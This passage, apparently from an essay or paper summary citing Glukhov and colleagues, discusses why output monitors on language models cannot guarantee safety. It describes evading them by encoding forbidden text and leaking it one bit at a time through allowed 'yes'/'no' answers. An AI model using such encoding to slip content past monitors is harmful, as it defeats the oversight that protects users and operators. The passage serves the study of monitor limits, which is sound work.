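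This proof assumes that the monitor sees only the output. If the user explained the code in the prompt, a classifier that reads both the prompt and the output might catch it. But a user can describe a code as a complicated program, and no general procedure can predict what every program will do without running it.

Glukhov and colleagues suggest literal rules as one way to get a guarantee. A monitor can always check whether a text contains a forbidden pattern or appears on a list of approved answers. But this guarantees only what the text says, and a reader may still learn something forbidden from it. Suppose a monitor allows only "yes" and "no". A user could ask the model to convert a forbidden text into ones and zeros, then request one digit at a time, with "yes" for one and "no" for zero. At eight digits per character, a 1,000-character text would take 8,000 questions, and the monitor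 would approve every answer.
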